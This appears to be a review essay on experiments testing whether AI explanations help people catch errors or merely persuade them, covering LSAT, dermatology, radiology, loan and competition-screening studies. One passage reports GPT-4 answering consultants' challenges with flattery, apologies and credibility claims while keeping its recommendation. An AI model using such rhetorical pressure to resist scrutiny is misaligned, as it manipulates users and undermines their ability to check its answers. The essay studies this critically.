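Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, measured the effect of an explanation separately from the effect of the AI's answer. In their first experiment, 27 master's students solved puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a three-by-three grid of shapes from eight options. Each student first answered alone, then could switch after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a few lines of text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap marking the parts of the image that most affected a specialised puzzle-solving network.

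| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved students' accuracy and left their confidence almost unchanged. The explanation made them more confident but, on balance, hardly changed their decisions or accuracy. In the 206 cases where a student had first disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, students were right about a third of the time both before and after the explanation. In those where the AI was right, their accuracy fell slightly after the explanation, from 64.8% to 62.0%, a net loss of three answers. With so few students, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

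In a second experiment, 100 students in five groups of 20 each tried ten hard puzzles. Four groups had help from an AI that was right on six of the ten, so copying every AI answer would have scored 60%. Students without AI got 24.6% right. Those who saw the AI's answer got 53.5%, those who also saw a heatmap got 55.0%, and those who also saw a written explanation got 57.0%. The last group saw the probability that the AI gave to each of the eight options, and got 60.5%.

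The written explanations seemed to do the most harm when the AI was wrong. Students who read them rejected a wrong answer and found the right one in only 13 of 80 cases (16.2%), compared with 30 of 80 (37.5%) for students who saw probabilities. The difference in error recovery across conditions just missed statistical significance at the usual .05 level (p = .055).

Another reason for caution is that the two groups judged answers from different AIs. One group saw Claude's answers with written explanations, and the other saw the specialised network's answers with probabilities. The researchers chose each group's puzzles separately so that each AI would be right on exactly six. The groups were therefore trying to catch different mistakes, and the network's may have been easier to catch.

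Cohen and colleagues also calculated how a simple rule would have performed, using answers the probability group had already given. The rule takes the AI's answer if its top option leads the second by more than ten percentage points, and otherwise keeps the student's answer. It would have scored 69.5%, better than any group.

### Explanations of law-school questions

The third experiment had a very different result. Eighty students each answered ten LSAT questions, again with an AI that was right on six. The AI was ChatGPT-5, and Bansal and colleagues had prepared the expert explanations.

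| Shown with the AI's answer | Right AI answers accepted | Error recovery | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Experts' explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

ChatGPT's explanations raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points. About 16 of those points came from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. Persuasion alone cannot explain the gain, because people who accepted every AI answer would have scored 60%.

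The improvement in error recovery is less certain than the improvement in accuracy. It is based on 38 corrections out of 80, compared with 22 out of 80. The paper also reports the same test statistic for both results, and one is probably a copying mistake. No group answered the LSAT questions without AI, so it is not known whether students with explanations did better than they would have alone.

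Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations suit the LSAT because both the question and the explanation are in words. A reader can compare a sentence about an argument directly with the argument, but has to turn a sentence about a grid of shapes back into a picture. This fits the verifiability argument. They also point out that the probabilities were worse on the LSAT. The puzzle-solving network often spread its probabilities over several options, so readers could see that its answer was uncertain. For the LSAT, the researchers asked ChatGPT to state its confidence in each option, and it frequently gave very high confidence to wrong answers.

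The first version of the paper, titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, concluded that fluent explanations raise confidence and reliance without reliably improving accuracy. It also called trust and perceived clarity poor guides to performance. The LSAT result fits neither claim well. In both of the larger experiments, the extra information that people rated most trustworthy also helped them most (probabilities for the puzzles and ChatGPT's explanations for the LSAT). The first version also reported a highly significant difference in recovery on the puzzles, but that test treated the calculated rule as if it were a separate group of people.

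In the revised version, Cohen and colleagues conclude only that no single kind of support was best for both tasks. They add that the task, the model, the explanations and the probabilities all changed between the experiments, so nobody can tell from them which change mattered. The evidence supports the revised conclusion better than the original one.

### Reasoning traces on similar questions

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much*, ran a much larger experiment with LSAT-style questions and found no benefit from explanations. Before the experiment, they had recorded a prediction that reasoning traces would improve accuracy. The 559 participants, all in the United States, each answered ten questions with access to a chatbot that was right on five of them. One group saw only the chatbot's final answers, another saw a summary of its reasoning and the answer, and a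 third read the full reasoning trace before pressing a button to reveal the answer.

| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions right (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Summaries raised trust but not accuracy, and their readers spent an average of 59 minutes on the study, compared with 43 for the answer-only group. Full traces raised trust about as much but lowered accuracy. All three groups greatly overestimated their performance, and the full-trace group did so the most.

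Participants also rated their confidence after each question, and reading the reasoning did not help them sense when they were wrong. In the answer-only group, confidence was 6.5 points higher (out of 100) on questions they got right than on those they got wrong. The difference was 6.2 points with summaries and 4.7 with full traces, which is too close to 6.5 to count as a real change.

The evidence on full traces is weaker than the evidence on summaries. OpenAI does not release GPT-5's raw traces, so the researchers took full traces from a smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, and used GPT-5 for the other two groups. They chose questions on which both models scored five out of ten, but the models may have made different mistakes and written in different styles. The full-trace group also had to press a button to see an answer. The comparison between summaries and answers alone has neither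 problem, since GPT-5 produced both and neither group had to press a button.

Participants' comments suggest that one reason the traces did not help is that some people did not use them to check answers. In the full-trace group, 35.3% described using the chatbot mainly as a source of answers, and 20.8% described working out their own answer first and then comparing it with the model's reasoning. In the summary group, the figures were 27.5% and 28.6%. Some readers of full traces also found them a burden, and one asked the model to "dumb it down".

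### Why the two LSAT results differ

Both teams used GPT-5 and hard questions of the same type, but one found a 24-percentage-point gain from explanations and the other found none.

Chance is unlikely to explain either result. Cohen's groups had only 20 people each, but if those students varied as much as Fernandes's participants did, chance would typically shift the difference between two groups of that size by about half a question out of ten. Cohen and colleagues found a difference of 2.4 questions. A 95% confidence interval calculated from Fernandes's figures puts the effect of summaries between a loss of 0.4 questions and a gain of 0.2, which excludes a gain as large as Cohen's.

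Having too few questions is a bigger problem than having too few participants. Cohen's students saw four wrong AI answers, and Fernandes's participants saw five. If the explanations for two of Cohen's four wrong answers happened to contain an obvious mistake, error recovery would rise considerably, and adding more participants would only confirm that those two mistakes were easy to see.

The AI's accuracy explains very little of the difference between Cohen's and Fernandes's results. Cohen's AI was right 60% of the time and Fernandes's 50%, and explanations that merely persuade people seem slightly more helpful when the AI is usually right. But if Cohen's students had accepted and corrected answers at the same rates with an AI that was right half the time, explanations would still have raised their accuracy by 23 percentage points.

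The groups without explanations differed much more. Cohen's students saw only which option the AI had picked and scored 48.5%, well below the 60% they would have got by copying the AI, so they evidently ignored a lot of good advice. Fernandes's answer-only group scored 61.8%, well above the AI's 50%. They could also message the chatbot as often as they liked, including to ask why it had picked an option. Some of them may have received explanations this way, which would shrink any benefit from adding a summary.

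Cohen and colleagues also had ChatGPT write one or two sentences about each of the four options and how it related to the argument in the question, rather than showing a reasoning summary. Readers could therefore compare all the options, including the right one when the model had picked another. The experts' explanations helped much less, possibly because Bansal and colleagues wrote them to support every option, including the wrong ones, whereas ChatGPT could say that an option failed.

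Full traces may also have done worse than summaries because they are harder to read. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance* (2025) reports that readers found raw traces from DeepSeek's R1 harder to understand and more mentally demanding than summaries or post-hoc explanations of them. Fernandes's participants, however, rated the workload about the same in all three groups, so if the full traces took more effort to read, participants didn't report it.

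Differences between the readers are another possible cause. Cohen and colleagues recruited science and engineering students through university mailing lists, paid them in Israeli shekels, and required good English but did not test it. Of Fernandes's 559 participants, 521 were native speakers. A plain restatement of each option probably helps people more when they are reading a dense English argument in a second language.

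Cohen's explanations most likely helped because they compared the options for people who otherwise saw only an answer letter, while Fernandes's summaries most likely added little because people could already question the chatbot. Neither study tested this. If this is right, the two results are compatible, and Fernandes's larger study is more relevant to everyday use, because people can nearly always ask an assistant to explain its answer.

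### More persuasive wording

If fluent text persuades people, more persuasive text should make it harder for them to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) tested this with 320 people. Each participant read short profiles and predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied predictions that were right about 70% of the time. Some participants saw only the predictions, and others also saw explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

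Accuracy did not fall as the explanations became more persuasive, although the researchers had predicted that it would. No style of explanation improved accuracy either. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none. Extremely persuasive explanations had less effect than neutral ones, perhaps because readers could tell that they were overdone.

Explanations increased people's reliance on the AI's wrong predictions at least as much as on its right ones, and people who saw only the prediction were better at telling the two apart. The researchers had not planned this comparison. About 30% of participants were more accurate than the AI when they saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation, compared with about 23% when the explanation was in one of the two persuasive styles, but this difference was not statistically significant. Both results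 are suggestive at best.

These results fit the verifiability argument. An explanation can include the fact that a student studies ten hours a week and has never failed a class, but the reader can already see that in the profile, and nothing in the explanation shows whether this student passed. Explanations in this task could therefore persuade readers but could hardly inform them. The task is a fair model of many predictions about people, but a poor model of asking an assistant to solve an equation.

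### Decisions with consequences

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 other screeners assessed 48 real entries to a competition on health equity. They worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with both the recommendation and the reasons given for it.

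Reasons don't seem to have helped screeners make better decisions. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that recommendations alone improved the quality of decisions, but recommendations with reasons did not. Screeners given reasons followed the recommendations more often and were less likely to challenge the AI when it was wrong. This is the clearest case of persuasion among these experiments, and it comes from people doing a real job. In medicine, *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that explanations made medical students' diagnoses 6.3 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate when it was wrong.

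Explanations can also affect people whose only say in a decision is to challenge it. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release, describes an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group got no explanation, another learned how the AI worked, and a third learned how it had reached its recommendation.

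On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. The researchers attribute most of the increase in trust to a feeling that the court was treating people with respect.

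The experiment did not address whether the rulings were right, so it can't show whether this effect is good. Explanations would save everyone trouble if they discouraged only hopeless appeals, but they would leave more wrong rulings in place if they discouraged all appeals equally. There is some reason to worry about the second possibility, because a general description of how an AI works reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as the explanation of the recommendation did. Such a description contains nothing about a person's own case, so it cannot help them judge whether the ruling was correct. Explanations made people in this experiment less inclined to contest decisions, although the case for a legal right to an explanation is that it helps people do so.

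### Averages across many studies

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, find that explanations have a small effect on trust and a small effect on performance.

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19 between how explainable an AI system is and how much people trust it. This is weak on the paper's own scale, where weak means between 0.1 and 0.3, although the abstract calls it moderate. Explainability therefore accounts for around 4% of the variation in trust. Results varied between studies far more than chance would produce, and most of the studies concerned older kinds of AI that do not generate text.

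*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) found that people who had an AI's advice with explanations did better than people with no help, but the advice alone might account for that difference. In studies that compared explained advice with unexplained advice, covering 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance only slightly. The reported gains were larger in studies with a higher risk of bias, meaning weaknesses in design or reporting that could distort the result, so the true gain may be smaller than the average. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

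A small average effect may also hide opposite effects on right and wrong answers, like those Bansal and Khanna found. How far these cancel out depends on how often the AI in each study was right. Averaging over more studies of the same kind won't solve this, so researchers would have to report the results for right and wrong answers separately.

The experiments suggest that explanations usually persuade people. In most of them, explanations increased trust or reliance, but they seldom helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The main exception is Cohen's LSAT experiment, which used an unusual kind of explanation and a task where readers could check the reasons against the text in front of them. Steyvers and colleagues also improved people's judgment, by changing how sure the explanations sounded.

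### An experiment that would settle the question

A better experiment would use several hundred questions instead of ten and show each participant a random selection. The researchers would ask one model each question repeatedly until it had given both a right answer and a wrong one, with an explanation for each. Half of the participants shown a question would see the right answer, and half would see the wrong one. Because the right and wrong answers would be to the same questions, question difficulty could not explain any difference in how often participants accepted each kind of answer.

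Separate groups would see the answer alone or with a reasoning summary, the full trace behind that summary, or a short comparison of every option. Fernandes and colleagues recommend taking the traces and summaries from the same model. Another group would see text of the same length that restates the question without giving reasons, because Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone makes people more confident. One more would see only the answer but could ask the model anything. Each group would need about 135 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy between two groups, given the spread in Fernandes's results. Measuring acceptance of right and wrong answers separately would take more people.

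Some questions should be easy to check once someone points out the reasons, and others impossible to check, like the predictions about students. Fernandes and colleagues suggest varying how easy the questions are to check within a single task, by giving people a calculator or a search tool for only some questions.

If explanations help people check answers, they should make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones only on questions they can check. If explanations mainly persuade, acceptance should rise on all kinds of questions, and the text without reasons might raise it nearly as much as the real explanations. If the comparison of options helps more than the answer alone but no more than a chat window, then Cohen and Fernandes were both right, and Cohen's students benefited from something that most users of an assistant can already get by asking.

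## Whether the reader's expertise changes the effect

According to the verifiability argument, explanations work by making answers easier to check. If so, the same explanation should help a reader who can check it and may mislead one who can't. Researchers have tested this most directly in medicine, where doctors and patients differ greatly in what they know.

### Skin photographs judged by the public and by doctors

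Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran one experiment with 623 people with no medical background and another with 153 primary care physicians. The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

Each lay person looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each one showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). An AI classifier diagnosed every photograph and was always right on ten and wrong on two. One group saw only the classifier's diagnosis and its confidence. The others also saw a heatmap, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. GPT-4V wrote reasons for whatever diagnosis the classifier had made,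 so its explanations were post-hoc.

The table gives the change in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with their accuracy without AI.

| Shown to lay people | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

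With only two possible diagnoses, people were correct whenever they accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one, so the table also shows how often they accepted the AI's answers. Compared with the bare diagnosis, written explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 4.8 points and of wrong answers by 6.5, so people became slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Overall accuracy still rose because the AI was right five times out of six. If people had responded the same way to a worse AI, written explanations would have lowered accuracy relative to the bare diagnosis once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

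The four kinds of help did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. Written explanations did extra harm when the AI was wrong, an effect that was narrowly significant (p = .035).

Lay people were also poor judges of the explanations. Three dermatologists rated each one for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, the advantage of written explanations over heatmaps and similar images was clearest among those the dermatologists rated low. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

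One of the misleading cases shows how a reader can check an explanation and still go wrong. The classifier labelled a harmless but irregular mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a real warning sign, and anyone can see in the photograph that the mole is uneven. A lay reader doesn't know how uneven a harmless mole can be, so the check appears to confirm the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues found few invented features in the explanations. The most common fault was citing features that were only partly present or hard to see. They acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone.

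### How well the physicians resisted wrong advice

The physicians had a much harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin diseases and typed as many as three possible diagnoses for each, without the patient's history or an examination. On their own, they put the right disease first 11.5% of the time. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, and using it raised the physicians' accuracy by 21.5 percentage points.

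Explanations did not add to that gain. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points when physicians saw only a diagnosis and by 17.7 points when it came with a written explanation. Zewe describes this as clinicians doing best without explanations, but only about 38 physicians saw each kind of help, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding an explanation runs from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4.

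A bare diagnosis may be enough for a physician because recognising a disease is easier than recalling it. Physicians included the right disease among their three guesses in 16.1% of cases without AI, and that share rose by 43.5 percentage points with AI. A doctor who hasn't thought of pityriasis rosea, a common rash, already knows most of what an explanation would tell her, so once she sees the name she can compare the photograph with what she remembers about the disease.

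When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whatever kind of explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their training and resisted bad advice. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the physicians started at only 11.5% accuracy. They could not have lost 21 points, as lay people could, who started at about 70%. If a physician would have named the wrong disease anyway, she could also follow the AI's bad advice without lowering her score.

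Because the two tasks were not comparable, Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called a participant *deferential* if that person was right only on cases where the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (p = .037). Participants with less expertise in skin disease were also more likely to be deferential.

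This comparison is fairer, but the measure mixes up deference with lack of knowledge. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would still, about three times out of four, miss all of the two or three cases the AI got wrong. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people had lower scores before they saw any advice (among lay people, 65.8% against 72.5%). Xu and colleagues take this to mean that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but people who make more mistakes will also miss more of the cases the AI got wrong, even without deferring to it. Counting how often each person adopted the AI's specific wrong diagnosis would avoid the problem.

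The physicians probably resisted bad advice better than the public would have, though how much better is unknown. The result for students suggests this, and it agrees with an experiment by Khanna and colleagues in which explanations made medical students less accurate when the AI was wrong.

Written explanations had one measurable benefit for physicians, which was better calibration between confidence and accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI, and the benefit remained when the AI was wrong. For lay people, written explanations made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong. Xu, quoted by Columbia DBMI, explains the contrast by saying that an expert checks an explanation against what they already know, while for a less experienced user "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence".

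Specialists may gain some accuracy too. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* tested 76 dermatologists on melanoma diagnosis, with an AI that gave explanations in terms dermatologists use. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone and 82.7% with explanations. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles they classified correctly. The gain was significant, but 20 dermatologists scored lower with explanations, while 34 scored higher and 22 scored the same.

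### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's view. Some diagnosed each photograph alone and then saw the AI's view. Others saw it at the start, answered, and then answered again with it hidden.

Seeing the AI's view first made no significant difference to final accuracy for either lay people or physicians, but it seems to have changed which cases they got right. Xu and colleagues report that both groups did worse on cases the AI got wrong when they saw its view first. The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 points higher on average with this order, but the difference was not significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group with written explanations. Each combination of order and explanation had only about 19 physicians, so that increase amounts to three or four people.

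Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Some earlier research supports the opposite order. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of radiologists by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, cites work in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctor had formed a hypothesis, but did little if they came afterwards.

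Both could be right, because the two orders guard against different mistakes. Seeing the AI's suggestion early helps a doctor who would not have thought of the disease, while committing to a diagnosis first protects a doctor who would have been right from being misled by a wrong suggestion. The better order therefore depends on which mistake is more common, which depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the doctor. Zewe reports that the dermatology researchers favour a compromise in which the user gives a hypothesis first and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider. This keeps the user's opinion independent and still brings up diseases the user has missed.

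### Radiologists and step-by-step reasons

Spitzer and colleagues tested 101 American radiologists, who could all be expected to understand the explanations and had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist typed a diagnosis for 20 real cases, based on a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, or a diagnosis explained step by step.

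In the table, a radiologist "followed" the AI if the two diagnoses matched. The ranges reflect whether the reasons given with the AI's diagnosis were correct.

| | Short answer | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's first diagnosis right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Right diagnoses followed | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
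| Wrong diagnoses followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step explanations was significant. Radiologists who read them were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer (p = .040). This looks like the benefit for experts that the dermatology experiment did not find.

The comparison has a serious confound, because asking GPT-4 to explain step by step also changed its diagnoses. The step-by-step output was right on 16 of the 20 cases and the short answer on 15. If one more right diagnosis turned every radiologist in a group from wrong to right on that case, it would add five points to the group's accuracy, leaving only about two of the 7.2 points for the explanation.

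Spitzer and colleagues made several adjustments, with mixed results. When they controlled statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and reasons were correct, radiologists given step-by-step explanations still had about 1.7 times the odds of being right as those given the short answer. When they kept only the cases on which all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. On those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step explanations, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer. Spitzer and colleagues point out that restricting the cases this way also removes those where AI made the most difference.

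With controls for the radiologists' experience and skills, the step-by-step explanations had a 7.0-point advantage over the short answers, which was not significant at the usual level (p = .081). The paper prints the same figures for another comparison, so they may be an error. Controls for decision time and text length reduced the advantage to 2.5 points. The step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words and the short answers 63. If longer explanations help because doctors spend more time thinking about them, controlling for length and time removes part of the effect.

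The third and fourth rows of the table show more about how the explanations worked. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help physicians find and correct the AI's errors, but this is true only in comparison with the list of five. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step explanations as with the short answer. Any advantage over the short answer came from radiologists being shown more right diagnoses and accepting them more often. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so anything that made them follow it more often would tend to raise their scores.

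The radiologists also did not seem to judge the AI's diagnosis by its reasons. Given step-by-step explanations, they followed 90.8% of correct diagnoses when the reasons were correct and 94.0% when the reasons were faulty. They may have recognised the right diagnosis from the scan and ignored the bad reasons, as a physician should, or they may not have read the reasons closely.

The short answer also gave some reasons, so the experiment compared a short explanation with a long one. In the example that Spitzer and colleagues print, the short answer mentions a mass in the eye and signs of spread in the liver and spine before concluding that the patient has metastatic cancer. The step-by-step version gives its diagnosis in the first sentence and the reasons afterwards, so it reads more like a post-hoc explanation than a reasoning trace.

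The effect varied little with the radiologists' expertise. Specialists who worked on cases from their own field gained 13.0 points from step-by-step explanations and 7.9 from short answers, compared with specialists who had no AI. The pattern was similar for general radiologists and for doctors with more or fewer years in radiology. But all of them were experts, so the effect could still differ greatly between radiologists and people who can't read a scan.

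### Where expertise did not help

The best evidence on experts who judge something without a clear right answer comes from a field experiment with MIT Solve. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, analysed its screeners' 3,002 decisions. People with AI were 19% more likely to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. In this version of the paper, people with AI made better decisions than people without it, whether or not they also saw its reasons.

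The latest version is less favourable to explanations, finding that only AI recommendations without explanations improved decisions. According to iStart, an independent panel of experts had judged which proposals deserved to advance. Screeners who read the AI's reasons rejected more of these deserving proposals because they accepted more of its mistaken rejections.

The first draft, from 2024, was titled *The Narrative AI Advantage?*. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of that draft, *The Future of Decision-Making*, called written reasons "particularly effective" because people followed them more.

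In the draft, Lane and colleagues also found that the effects were the same for experts as for other screeners. They counted MIT Solve's employees, financial sponsors and reviewers as experts. These people know how the competition works, but a sponsor may know no more than other screeners about whether a health project will succeed. The result is therefore weak evidence that real experts are equally easy to persuade.

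The kind of criterion mattered more than the kind of screener. On subjective criteria, which depend on opinion, screeners followed the AI 12 points more often when it gave reasons. On objective criteria, which concern facts in the application, reasons did not change how often they followed it. When screeners clicked more on the AI's factual objections, they were also more likely to overrule them, especially if the AI had given reasons. This is what one would expect if screeners used the reasons to check facts but had nothing to check opinions against, although people who already doubted the AI may have clicked more.

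### Asking for more reasons, or for none

An expert who doubts an answer can ask the assistant to defend it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who did this while using GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

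When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 usually kept to it and added supporting statistics. If they pressed further, the replies contained apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. After more questions, the replies combined claims to credibility, further arguments and attempts at rapport. The consultants were trying to check the answer, but everything new they received came from the source they doubted. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and asking for neutral answers instead of confident ones.

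*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, and the 72 may be those who challenged the model. Stephen Downes, who writes about technology in education, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the business case may have no correct answer, in which case defending a recommendation is not obviously a fault. Both objections are reasonable. GPT-4 is several generations old by late 2026, and newer models may respond differently. The findings also describe what the model wrote, not how often consultants ended up with a worse recommendation. Still, they suggest a limit to the benefit of being able to ask a chatbot for its reasons, which may have helped the answer-only group in the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues.

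Other people don't ask for explanations at all. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender and decided on real loans of $10,000. According to Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*, the 2,512 participants saw pairs of unemployed applicants, and the AI put one applicant's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could approve only the safer loan, as the AI recommended, or approve both. They were not professional lenders. Chan's preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), was to recruit them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants.

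In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of it. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than others to want the prediction and less likely to want the explanation. In a version that drew attention to fairness, they were about ten percentage points more likely to skip the explanation. The difference almost disappeared when the applicants' race and gender were hidden, so these participants were probably avoiding evidence of discrimination rather than extra reading.

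Participants who learned from an explanation that the AI had penalised non-white or female applicants were more likely to overrule its recommendation. The explanation made them less compliant because it gave them a reason to object that they could not have found in the recommendation alone.

Chan's second experiment tested how much people value an explanation when they have information the AI lacks. Participants saw that an AI had rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had not worked for two years. They said how much they would pay for an explanation that would confirm or rule out this cause. They then learned that the borrower had spent the two years on a full-time professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap was the reason for the rating, the rating was probably wrong. Yet the amount people would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%,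 only when the researchers guided people through this reasoning.

This could matter for experts, who often know relevant facts that the AI lacks. A doctor who knows that a patient's scar came from an accident can dismiss a diagnosis based on the scar, but only if she learns that the AI used it. If professionals make the same mistake as Chan's participants, they will undervalue explanations exactly when their own knowledge would make those explanations useful.

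### Expertise, the task or the format

Explanation format is the least convincing account of these results. Lay people and physicians in the dermatology experiments saw the same four kinds of help, so format cannot explain why the two groups responded differently. Among radiologists, format changed together with the accuracy of the advice, so their effects are hard to separate. The strongest evidence that format matters is how often radiologists followed wrong diagnoses from the list of five, but the wrong diagnoses came from different cases across formats.

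Expertise alone doesn't explain the pattern either. It probably protected physicians somewhat, but MIT Solve's experts were as easily persuaded as everyone else, and specialist radiologists gained about as much as general ones. The task matters because it determines whether expertise gives readers something to check an explanation against. A dermatologist knows how irregular a harmless mole can be, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about whether a new health project will prove valuable. The best account therefore combines expertise and task, with explanations helping readers who can compare the reasons with something they know or can look up, and mostly persuading the rest. The loan experiment fits this account, because anyone can understand that an AI has penalised an applicant for being a woman. So does Cohen and colleagues' explanation of why written reasons suited the LSAT better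 than the visual puzzles.

On this account, people with partial knowledge, such as medical students, should benefit most. But medical students were more deferential than physicians and did worse with explanations when the AI was wrong. People with partial knowledge may find an explanation plausible but be unable to find the mistake in it.

To separate expertise from the task and the format, researchers would have to show lay people, medical students, primary care physicians and dermatologists the same photographs with the same AI diagnoses, half of them wrong. The photographs would need to be easy enough that wrong advice could lower every group's accuracy. For each photograph, several explanation formats should all support the same diagnosis, so that no format comes with better advice than another. If the effect depends on format rather than expertise, the same formats should do best in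 every group. If expertise protects people in general, experts should accept fewer wrong diagnoses even when nothing in the photograph could settle the question.

Doctors also differ from lay people in confidence and in how used they are to taking responsibility for decisions, so comparing existing groups cannot isolate the effect of knowledge. Researchers could teach a random half of the lay participants how uneven an ordinary mole can be. If this half then rejected more of the wrong diagnoses based on asymmetry, but no more of the wrong diagnoses based on colour, their new ability to check asymmetry would be the cause.

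## Which forms of explanation help people catch errors

An assistant can give the same answer with links, a paragraph of reasons, a list of steps, objections or a confidence rating. Some of these help people catch errors more than others, and people do not always prefer the ones that help most.

### Links and written reasons

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested links and written reasons separately. They asked 308 American adults factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from an AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared these answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, so that Theta was right on four of the eight questions each person saw. Each answer appeared alone, with a paragraph of reasons, with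 three links, or with both the reasons and the links.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Reasons | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Reasons and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

In the first row, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones. This is because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to match what people already believed. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the scores.

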